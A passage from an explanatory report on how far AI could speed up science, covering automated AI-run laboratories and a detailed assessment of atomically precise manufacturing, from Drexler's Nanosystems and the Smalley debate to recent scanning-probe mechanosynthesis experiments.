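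He claims only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the favourite. The film of the apple could not settle which theory was right, because Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree by at most about a nanometre for an object falling one metre near the Earth's surface, and one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Astronomers found some of the first good evidence for Einstein's theory in 1919 by using telescopes to measure how the Sun's gravity bent starlight during a solar eclipse. A superintelligence might have known exactly which measurement to make, but it would still have needed the telescopes and the eclipse.

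Even the humans in the story eventually need experiments. Before they can act in the aliens' universe, they read the aliens' physics papers and then get an unsuspecting alien to mix chemicals for them. Yudkowsky says they learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. This seems the most useful part of his argument, because human science has also produced enormous amounts of data that nobody has fully understood.

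Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a set of repeated DNA sequences in bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He thinks hundreds of similar discoveries may be possible if someone makes the right connections. A small number of people make most of the big discoveries in biology, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

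The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, though. Researchers did not show by experiment until 2007 that the sequences were part of a bacterial immune system, and they then had to discover which molecules did the cutting. A superintelligence in 1990 might have guessed some of this, but it would have had much less evidence than it seems in hindsight.

Choosing experiments well can reduce both the number needed and the time spent waiting for results. Suppose that one of 1,000 ingredients is ruining a chemical reaction. Testing them one at a time could take almost 1,000 tests. A chemist who leaves out half of the remaining ingredients each time needs only ten tests, but has to wait for each result before planning the next. A cleverer chemist can prepare ten mixtures at the start, chosen so that the pattern of successes and failures identifies the harmful one, and test them all in a single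 round. Real problems are rarely this simple, since several ingredients may interact and tests sometimes give the wrong answer.

*AI for Science in Space* (2026), a survey of automated research, distinguishes between gains from choosing experiments better and gains from faster machines. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one projection for materials research in which letting an algorithm choose the next experiment yields a gain of 5 to 20 times. In the same projection, robots yield only a factor of 2, and working day and night yields another factor of 2 to 3.

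**Running experiments in parallel.** A person can usually run only a few experiments a day. Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast, could start up to 1,000 a day, according to *Infrastructure First* (2026). *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a team tested 30 catalysts in two hours.

These figures measure how many experiments a laboratory completes, but each experiment may still take as long as before. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a chemist who needs half a day for each. The machine handled 16 samples at once, so a single experiment still took about four and a half hours. Running samples in parallel works well for searching through a list of catalysts, but the gain is much smaller if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

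Simulation can save time by catching problems before an experiment or by replacing the experiment altogether. An automated laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University first runs planned experiments on a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory and its equipment, to catch mistakes and hazards. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure have replaced many laboratory measurements. If AI could make similar predictions for whole cells or machines, computations would replace many of the remaining experiments and would speed up along with other computer work.

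### Chaos, poor measurements and uncalibrated simulations

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately gives only about 20 more days of useful prediction, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. To gain another 20 days, the forecaster needs a further thousandfold improvement. Extra computing power can't help once the measurements are the main source of error, and in practice even vastly more of it extends the forecast only a little.

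This limit is real but narrower than people sometimes suggest, because engineers often don't need to predict a chaotic system far ahead. They can instead measure it continually and correct it as it changes, or choose designs that avoid the chaotic conditions, and intelligence is useful for both.

Poor measurements are a more common problem. Amodei used to collect data on the proteins in cells, and he recalls how much the data left out, such as which cells a protein came from, where in the cell it was and when in the cell's life it appeared. If an instrument doesn't record something and nothing else in the data correlates with it, analysis can't recover it. Researchers then need a better instrument, which someone has to design, build and calibrate.

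Simulations depend on measurements too. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and its designers could test its predictions against structures that were not in its training data. For many questions about living cells, no comparable collection exists. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that predicting how a cell will behave remains difficult without comprehensive data on how cells respond when researchers disturb them. Scientists also tend not to publish failed experiments, so a model trained on the literature learns mostly from successes.

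A superintelligence could have robots collect exactly the data it lacked. This would take a large programme of experiments, but the programme would only need to happen once, and each later project could use the resulting simulation. The first few discoveries in a field might therefore come much more slowly than later ones, which would fit Amodei's expectation that AI gradually finds ways round its limits.

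### Results from AI-run laboratories

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and OpenAI ran one of the largest tests so far. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes their attempt to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The reaction involves dozens of ingredients, and researchers had already spent years looking for better mixtures.

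OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots in Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston prepared them in tiny wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 different mixtures. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure how much each well had made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

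Ginkgo's staff still wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and corrected solutions that the machines could not dispense accurately. GPT-5 suggested various enzymes, but most weren't for sale, so the laboratory left them out. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after the staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and GPT-5 had just gained access to the internet and to the paper with the previous record. The experiment didn't compare GPT-5 with human scientists using the same robots, so it can't separate GPT-5's contribution from everything else. One of the best mixtures worked less well for other proteins. The team tried twelve, and the mixture made only six in amounts large enough to see on a standard test.

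The timing is more informative than the cost. A reaction normally took 20 hours, so the six rounds account for five days, or about 3% of the six months. Most of the remaining time must have gone into preparation, queues for machines, repairs and planning, much of which better robots and software could shorten. The last three rounds took only two months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and here iteration was slow for reasons that had little to do with biology. Better robots and software would help much less with an experiment that has to run for a year.

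Setting up the robots is one of these delays. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, scientists and engineers can spend weeks working out the steps of a single automated experiment. The laboratory has built an AI agent that quickly turns a scientist's goals into instructions for the robot (PNNL, 2026).

A second well-known case is the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix, heat and analyse powders to make new materials. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that it now runs cycles of experiments about 100 times faster than a human researcher. But the robots still jam or spill samples at night, and a graduate student then has to log in and try to fix the problem. In 2023, the lab's researchers announced that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper, after outside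 scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A laboratory that produces results 100 times faster also needs much faster checking, or mistakes will accumulate.

Robots' clumsiness is another obstacle, at least for now. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, tested a system based on a GPT model on a weighing task. The system chose the right action in all ten trials but completed the task in only eight, and the robot sometimes dropped things or had to grasp them again. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but if the true rate were 20% per step, a procedure with ten such steps would succeed only about one time in nine without human help.

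## How atomically precise manufacturing would work and whether physics allows it

A chemist usually makes a molecule by mixing ingredients in a liquid, where they collide at random, and choosing conditions in which the right ones react. Atomically precise manufacturing would instead use tiny machines to press reactive molecules against a solid object at chosen places, so that each new bond forms where the designer wants it. Its advocates call this mechanosynthesis. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, and the case for it rests mainly on calculations that K. Eric Drexler published in 1992.

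### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

In a 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories building smaller factories, until the smallest could work with single atoms. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) quotes Feynman's claim that the principles of physics do not "speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom".

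In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed that engineers could start by learning to design proteins, then build molecular machines out of them and use the machines to position reactive molecules. He argued that heat would not prevent this, because it moves the parts by only "a modest fraction of interatomic distances" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described small robots, or assemblers, that could build copies of themselves. It also warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario now known as "grey goo". He made the technical case in his 1991 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and in the book based on it, *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanosystems* starts with the physics of heat, quantum effects,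 radiation damage and chemical reactions. It then presents designs for bearings, motors and computers, combines them into a factory, and discusses how such a factory might be developed from existing tools. The factory uses computer-controlled conveyors and fixed machines, with no roaming robots.

Living cells contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which join amino acids one at a time into a protein, in the order set by a strand of RNA. Ribosomes prove that a molecular machine can control which bonds form. But they are weak evidence that the rest of Drexler's factory would work, because they are soft, work in water and make flexible chains, whereas the factory would be stiff, work in a vacuum and make solids resembling diamond.

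### The proposed factory, step by step

*Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory that weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of product in about an hour. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the design, a solution of small organic molecules passes through ten stages of machines, each larger and slower than the one before.

According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, natural gas, propane or acetylene would supply the carbon, and small amounts of other molecules would supply elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. These molecules would arrive in a liquid, and the factory would first have to separate them from everything else in it. Pockets in the factory's wall, each shaped to hold one kind of molecule, would carry the right ones inside. Using several pockets in a row would remove more impurities at each step. Freitas and Merkle describe a design for acetylene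 in which the pocket is a carbon tube 0.7 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide and 2 nanometres long, set in a block of diamond. The block slides inwards, and a thin rod forces a molecule out of the tube into a chamber.

There, two silicon atoms that can form more bonds attach to the molecule and act as a handle, which keeps it from drifting away and lets the machine control which way it faces. Freitas and Merkle concede that this tool needs more modelling, and that tin or germanium might work better than silicon.

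Next, the tool has to leave its carbon on the workpiece. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) illustrates one of Drexler's proposed reactions, which takes three movements. The tool holds a very reactive carbon atom by a double bond. The machine pushes this atom into a strained bond on the workpiece, where it attaches without an energy barrier. The machine then twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls it away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon behind. All this must happen in a vacuum, because the carbon atom would otherwise react with almost any molecule it touched.

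Drexler describes two kinds of machine for placing atoms. A mill carries tools and workpieces on belts that press them together, and repeats one operation. An arm can be programmed to move to different positions. Drexler's arm would be 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide, with 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, not counting its base and controls. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a mill could place a million atoms a second and an arm half a million. The mill is also about twenty times lighter, so it could place about 40 times as many atoms per second for its weight. The arm is far more versatile.

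In Drexler's example, mills make standard blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms join these into larger blocks, larger arms join those into still larger ones, and so on until the product is complete. Drexler calls this convergent assembly. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if every stage joined a thousand parts into one, nine stages would be enough to build a one-kilogram carbon object from single atoms.

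The factory is fast because its parts are small. An arm a metre long that moves at a metre per second can make about one movement a second, while an arm a millionth as long can make about a million at the same speed. Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, concludes that small machinery can process about a million times more material for its weight than large machinery. The large machines at the final stage limit the whole factory's output, which is why a kilogram takes an hour rather than a fraction of a second.

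Finally, the factory must get rid of its heat, which Drexler calculates at 1.1 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater gives off. He designed a coolant of fine ice particles in liquid pentane for a much more intense source of heat. A litre of it absorbs about 120 kilojoules as the ice melts, based on the figures in Rintamaki (2024), *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, so the factory would need only about half a litre a minute.

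However, 1.1 kilowatts is a demanding target. It amounts to about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per carbon atom in the product, or one-seventh of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. The machinery would therefore have to recover most of the energy its reactions release. If it wasted one bond's worth of energy per atom, it would give off 8 kilowatts of heat, which would require more cooling or slower production but would not make the factory impossible.

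### Thermal jitter

At room temperature, every part of the arm shakes. The typical displacement of its tip is:

jitter = √(kT ÷ k_s)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the arm's stiffness, the force needed to move the tip a given distance. At 300 kelvins, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Freitas gives 10 newtons per metre as a typical stiffness for diamond-like parts of this size. The jitter is then about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a seventh of the length of a carbon–carbon bond (0.15 nanometres).

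The average displacement is only a seventh of a bond length, but in a factory that places 10²⁵ atoms, very rare, large displacements also matter. Drexler assumes that the tip can be about 0.15 nanometres out of place before it causes an error. Pushing it that far takes an energy E of ½ × k_s × (0.15 nm)², and the factor e^(−E/kT) is a rough estimate of how often heat supplies that much energy.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Jitter (nanometres) | E, in units of kT | e^(−E/kT) |
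|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 2.7 | about 7% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 27 | about 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 0.014 | 54 | about 10⁻²⁴ |

Making the arm twenty times stiffer nearly eliminates failures from this cause, which would otherwise be constant. Drexler therefore wants short, thick arms made of something like diamond, with a stiffness of at least 20 newtons per metre.

Quantum mechanics also blurs an atom's position, but by less. Freitas estimates the blur at 0.015 nanometres for a carbon atom held by one bond. His formula leaves out a factor of 2π, and correcting it reduces the estimate to about 0.006 nanometres.

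### How many arms a factory needs

Twelve grams of carbon contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. A single tip that placed one atom a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ years to place them all, more than a million times the age of the universe. A tip that placed a million atoms a second would place 3.6 billion in an hour, so placing all of them in an hour would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tips.

Freitas and Merkle allow about 10 million atoms for an arm with its supports, so 1.7 × 10¹⁴ arms would weigh only about 30 milligrams. Making them would be difficult, because no conventional factory could build a hundred trillion identical arms. The arms would have to build each other, which would take 48 doublings starting from one arm.

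Atomically precise manufacturing depends on a low error rate. Drexler calculates that a mature factory would make about one error in 10¹⁵ operations. If each operation placed one atom, a kilogram of carbon would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms, a tiny share of the total. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's simplest self-copying machine, with about 20 million atoms, could work with one error in 10⁸. On the same assumption, about four out of five copies would be flawless. With one error in a million, each copy would have about 20 misplaced atoms, and practically none would be perfect.

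Existing tools are too slow to check these error rates. At one operation a second, testing a rate of one in 10¹⁵ would take more than 30 million years, and even one in 10⁸ would take about three years. Until someone builds a fast machine, the figures for a mature factory have to come from theory.

Jacob Rintamaki, who does nanotechnology experiments, compared the main claims in *Nanosystems* with the book's own calculations and with more recent technology.

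| Drexler's claim | Rintamaki's judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Positioning molecules to about 0.1 nanometres | Already demonstrated |
| Over a million operations a second per device | Not unreasonable |
| A kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds | Undecided, because nobody is close to convergent assembly |
| Computers doing 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt | Plausible, but needs much more mathematics |
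| Large objects with a tensile strength above 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | Probably too high |
| Motors producing over 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre | Not believable for large volumes |

He concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower and weaker than Drexler expected. But his detailed review had reached only the fifth of sixteen chapters, so it did not yet cover the chapter on mechanosynthesis, which has the most disputed chemistry.

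### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his 2001 article in Scientific American, argues that Drexler's robots will never arrive.

In his article, Smalley argues that a robot controlling a chemical reaction would have to hold every nearby atom as well as the one it was adding, because a chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it. The robot would need a separate finger for each atom. These fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the reaction region, which is about one nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often cling to the finger and could not be released in the right place.

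In an exchange of four letters that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would hold a whole molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without fingers. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can choose another reaction, change the groups around it or aim for a different product.

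Smalley then argued instead that a machine that worked like an enzyme would need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes and would bring molecules together with conveyors and positioning devices. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing molecules together does not make them react as intended, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. A robot arm would cause some reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

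Drexler's side of the argument about fingers has held up better than Smalley's. Since 2003, microscope tips have picked up single silicon atoms and put them back down, which shows that sticking to the tip does not always prevent an atom from being placed. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) reports that a flat surface can replace Smalley's fingers by holding molecules in line while they react. Smalley was also wrong that precise chemistry always needs a liquid. Manufacturers already grow diamond from gas, although over a whole surface rather than at one chosen atom.

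Smalley's point about the short list is much harder to dismiss. Drexler needs dozens of reactions that each work almost every time, and someone has to find and test each one, even if positioning is possible in general. Smalley had accepted the mechanical part. Freitas quotes him as writing that on scales above one nanometre, Drexler's robot assembler "almost certainly will work", so the dispute was about what happens below that scale.

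### Surfaces that rearrange

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who manipulates atoms with microscopes, raised more specific problems with a detailed proposal Freitas had published for the first steps of building with diamond. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which promoted atomically precise manufacturing, defended the proposal. Their correspondence runs to 56 pages, according to *Debating the feasibility of molecular manufacturing*, a guide by the physicist Richard Jones.

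Much of the debate concerned surface reconstruction. Atoms at the surface of a crystal lack some of the neighbours they would have inside it, which leaves them with unused bonds. As a result, they often move and pair with each other in a new pattern. Adding or removing one atom may therefore cause its neighbours to shift, so that the next planned step no longer fits the surface.

Drexler's solution is to work with diamond and cover its surface in hydrogen. Each hydrogen atom uses up a spare bond, so the carbon atoms underneath don't rearrange, or "reconstruct". The machine removes the hydrogen from one spot, adds carbon there and covers the spot with hydrogen again if necessary. In *Quotations for the week*, Jones accepts that the lack of reconstruction makes hydrogen-covered diamond "by far the best candidate" for mechanosynthesis. Moriarty also called it a "careful and clever choice" in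 an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*.

But this answer works only for materials that behave like diamond. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, argues that reliable procedures are possible only for a narrow range of carefully chosen materials, and that claims about factories making "virtually anything" are fundamentally flawed. Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to promote nanotechnology, replied in a discussion on its website that this doesn't rule out finding the procedures. Both could be right. Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist, so Moriarty's objection applies more to some of Drexler's followers than to *Nanosystems*.

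A factory limited to diamond-like solids could still make very strong parts and perhaps compact computers. But it might not be able to make the copper, steel and silicon devices that Smalley asked about, and many forecasts of abundance depend on factories that can make nearly everything.

### Friction, wear and contamination

At a public debate in Nottingham in 2005, scientists in the audience asked about friction and contamination. Friction often causes trouble in small machines because they have a lot of surface for their volume. Drexler answers that perfectly smooth, stiff surfaces can slide past each other with almost no resistance if their atoms don't line up. Freitas calculates that a bearing 2 nanometres in radius, spinning a million times a second, would lose about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts.

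If all 49 parts of every arm turned on such a bearing, the 1.7 × 10¹⁴ arms in the earlier example would lose a total of about 0.03 watts to friction. Drexler's heat figure, scaled down to 12 grams an hour, is about 13 watts. Friction could be a hundred times the estimate and still fit within that figure, but not a thousand times. Rintamaki reports that researchers studying mechanical computers have found more kinds of friction than Drexler included. Mark Friedenbach, whose comments Rintamaki published alongside the review, responded that those losses would not apply to motors or gearboxes. Only measurements on real molecular bearings could settle the disagreement, and Rintamaki thinks friction in such machines is still poorly understood.

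In its analysis of wear, *Nanosystems* counts a part as broken once a single atom is knocked out of place, so damage never builds up gradually. This assumption simplifies the calculations, but Rintamaki, citing a criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks it overlooks a real problem. A slightly damaged machine might keep running and make faulty parts for a long time before anyone noticed. Spare machines and regular testing would reduce the problem but would add weight and complexity.

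The feedstock would have to be very pure. Each arm in the example would use nearly two billion acetylene molecules an hour. If one molecule in a billion were a contaminant, each arm would receive about two contaminants an hour, and one might be enough to ruin a tool. At one in 10¹⁵, an arm would receive one about every 60 years. The sorting stages would have to achieve that purity, the seals would have to keep out air and water, and the machinery would have to avoid shedding atoms of its own. No one has demonstrated such a system, though the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

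Background radiation would break some machines however well they were designed. Freitas puts the failure rate at several per cent a year for a well-designed machine of one cubic micrometre. A desktop factory would contain trillions of these machines, so some would always be broken and others would need to take over their work.

### The missing path from today's tools

Even with a sound design, someone would still have to work out how to build the first machine. The factory uses stiff diamond arms to make stiff diamond parts, and nobody has an arm to start with. Drexler admits that such stiff structures will be "among the most challenging synthetic targets", so they are not what scientists could make first. He chose them because they are easy to simulate. A block of diamond can hardly change shape, so a small mistake in the model matters less than it would for a protein, which folds and flexes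 in ways that depend on small differences in energy.

*Nanosystems* works backwards from a diamond factory. A simpler machine in a sealed, dry chamber could build the factory. A softer machine working in liquid could build that simpler machine, and chemists could make the softer one from large molecules that assemble themselves. Drexler still favours starting with proteins, and believes AI has removed the main obstacle to designing them. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that a long chain of developments remains, and that design will again be the bottleneck.

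In 2005 Moriarty described computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules as "demonstrably valid", but said *Nanosystems* lacks the "low-level machine language", the exact chemical steps for a given material. At the time, nobody had carried out the simplest step in the book, mechanically removing one hydrogen atom, and no research programme aimed to develop such steps.

Rintamaki divides the route into five milestones: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and a first object large enough to see. In 2024 he counted only the first as achieved, and further atom-placing experiments followed in 2025 and 2026. Reading *Nanosystems* made him more doubtful that an advanced AI could solve the problem by computation alone. He expects AI models of molecules to get much better, but thinks a device with so many parts will need repeated experiments. A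 superintelligence could speed up most of the work if design is the bottleneck, as Drexler argues, but it would have to wait for a long series of laboratory results if Rintamaki is right.

### The reviews of 2006 and 2015

The US Congress asked for an assessment, and a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, held a workshop in February 2005. The committee published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at the scale of single atoms, but it saw a "vast gulf" between the slow experiments of the time and mass production. It wrote that machines like Drexler's would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects.

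The committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The Foresight Institute reported that the committee recommended experiments to test the abstract models. The review took the proposal seriously, and advocates often cite it as support, but finding no error did not confirm the calculations, which depend on reactions that nobody has tried.

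Open Philanthropy, a foundation deciding whether to fund work on the technology's risks, revisited the question in about 2015 and spoke to five people, including Drexler, Phoenix, Moriarty and Jones. They generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but disagreed about which parts. Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones. Drexler and Phoenix thought that, with a lot of money and agreement on which approach to take, a version that changed society might be developed in less than ten years. The other technical experts expected it to take longer.

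Open Philanthropy found no generally accepted proof that the technology could work and no accepted refutation. It had not examined the technical arguments itself, so its report is better evidence of what five experts believed than of whether they were right. Two of the five were leading advocates of the technology. Umbrello and Baum (2018) write in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that the technology "may not be feasible" but that its possible effects justify studying it.

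### Possible, buildable and cheap

It is reasonable to believe that no physical law forbids atomically precise manufacturing, at least for diamond-like materials. Under the known laws, a stiff arm can hold a molecule steady at room temperature, and the figures for heat and the number of arms are not absurd. Ribosomes and microscope experiments show that machines can direct individual reactions. Freitas wrote in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology "violates no physical laws" and that the question was no longer "if" but "when", although the second claim does not follow from the first.

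The laws of physics may allow an atomically precise factory, but whether anyone can build one depends on chemistry that can't be worked out from those laws in advance. The factory would need a set of reactions that almost never fail, bearings that last, extremely pure inputs and a series of intermediate machines, each capable of making the next. Any of these could prove impossible to achieve in practice. For example, Smalley's short list of reactions might be enough to make a block of diamond but not the factory's own arms, in which case the factory could never copy itself.

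Freitas and Merkle suggest that products might eventually cost between $1 and $1,000 a kilogram, mainly because a factory that copies itself costs little more than its raw materials. They put the price of propane, which is 82% carbon by weight, at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram, so the carbon for a kilogram of diamond would cost at most about 60 cents. But they leave out development, distribution and legal costs, and they assume that the factory works as designed. If it had to discard most of its output, or broke down before making its own weight in parts, self-copying would stop and manufacturers would again have to pay to build each arm by other means.

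## Building with single atoms in the laboratory

Scientists have moved single atoms since 1990 with the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). This instrument holds a sharp metal needle, the tip, about a nanometre above a surface that conducts electricity. A small voltage between them makes electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling. This current falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of distance. As the tip sweeps across the surface, a motor raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and a computer turns these movements into a map on which single atoms appear as bumps.

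The tip can also push atoms around. In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used one to position xenon atoms on nickel, to which xenon sticks only weakly. In the mid-1990s, physicists learned to break far stronger chemical bonds, using electrons from the tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. This led to hydrogen lithography, in which an operator coats silicon with hydrogen, removes the hydrogen in a chosen pattern and lets in a gas that reacts only with the bare spots. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, write that the method has produced single-atom transistors and quantum logic gates, but that the gas molecules land facing in random directions, so it has achieved truly atomic precision with only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic.

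Microscopists usually slide atoms across a surface, and much less often pick them up or set them down. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the microscope's tip in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*. To get sharp images, an operator often presses the tip into the surface until a useful arrangement of atoms happens to form at its end. Nobody knows the exact arrangement, and it can change whenever the tip gains or loses an atom. The team, which includes Drexler's critic Philip Moriarty, built a compact cluster of three copper atoms by adding atoms from the tip, whereas sliding the same atoms together produces a straight row. But the tip often dropped a clump of atoms when the team wanted only one.

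### A microscope turned upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, has found a way around the problem of the unknown tip. Its sister company, the Canadian Bank Note Company, makes banknotes and passports. The technology news site BetaKit reports that the project has a budget of 220 million Canadian dollars, including 40 million from the federal government. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the company's main papers.

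CBN swaps the roles of the tip and the surface. The upper part of its microscope is a silicon chip three millimetres wide, with a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres high that points downwards. Heating the pyramid to 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts it and leaves a clean, flat terrace of silicon atoms at its end, tens of nanometres across, where the building takes place. A second piece of silicon sits below, with molecules scattered over it. Each molecule has three legs that bond to the silicon and a rigid cage that contains one germanium atom. A pair of carbon atoms, capped with iodine, sits on top of the cage.

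When the chip passes over an upright molecule, the molecule works like an upward-pointing tip, and the microscope records an image of the chip. Chemists made all the molecules to the same design, so the operator knows which atoms are at the top. The operator can then make the same molecule react with the chip.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how CBN transfers a pair of carbon atoms to a chip coated with hydrogen:

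1. The operator finds an upright tool from the image it gives, and uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip. This leaves two silicon atoms with unused bonds.
2. Away from that spot, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine cap comes off. The image becomes less sharp, which confirms that the carbon pair is now exposed and very reactive.
3. The operator lines up the carbon pair with the centre of the two bare silicon atoms.
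4. With the voltage at zero, the microscope brings the two surfaces together and pulls them apart again. It goes 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and takes an image after each attempt, until the image changes.
5. On the successful attempt, the upper carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom on the chip. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The pair stays on the chip and bonds to the second silicon atom as well.
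6. The operator moves to an unused tool and takes a sharp image of the result.

Only the fourth and fifth steps are mechanosynthesis, because the others rely on voltage. Barrera and colleagues calculated how pushing the surfaces together affects a simpler reaction, the removal of a hydrogen atom. When the surfaces are too far apart, the hydrogen has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, some 3,500 times the typical thermal energy at 4 kelvins. The barrier shrinks as the surfaces approach and finally disappears, at which point the reaction needs neither heat nor current.

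### Three sets of results

**Removing hydrogen, December 2025.** Barrera and colleagues carried out the simplest step in *Nanosystems*, removing exactly one hydrogen atom, in 27 of 28 tries. In the one failure, the tool broke, and the next push stripped hydrogen from a large part of the chip. Only 20 of the 27 gaps were in the intended place, according to their supplementary data. They then removed a second atom near the first in all 24 tries, and 21 of those gaps were in the intended place.

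**Adding carbon, May 2026.** Cowie and colleagues built two carbon chains side by side, each four atoms long, and counted how often each step worked.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
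| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the yields gives about a 70% chance that all four steps succeed. The team also placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

The microscope doesn't identify elements directly, so the team inferred what it had made by comparing images with simulations. The evidence for the pairs is strong, partly because CBN researchers have made the same structure from two ordinary gases, as they report in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026). It is weaker for the four-atom chains, because nobody had reported one on silicon before and the simulated image has a feature missing from the real one. Cowie and colleagues attribute the missing feature to the microscope's limited resolution.

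**Removing silicon, June 2026.** In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same carbon tool on silicon without the hydrogen coat. The tool left its carbon on the chip in only 107 of 197 tries (54%), and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The much higher yields in May came from preparing the site so that the carbon could easily bond in only one place.

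Blue and colleagues then designed a tool specifically for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 tries, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.8% (at 95% confidence). The team used it to dig an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size.

CBN did most of this work at about 4 kelvins, the temperature of liquid helium, in a vacuum with less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. It did 100 of the 163 silicon removals at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. By the jitter formula in the previous section, a part shakes about four times as far at 77 kelvins as at 4, and about twice as far at room temperature as at 77. The result at 77 kelvins is therefore encouraging for Drexler's room-temperature factory, but it covers only one reaction.

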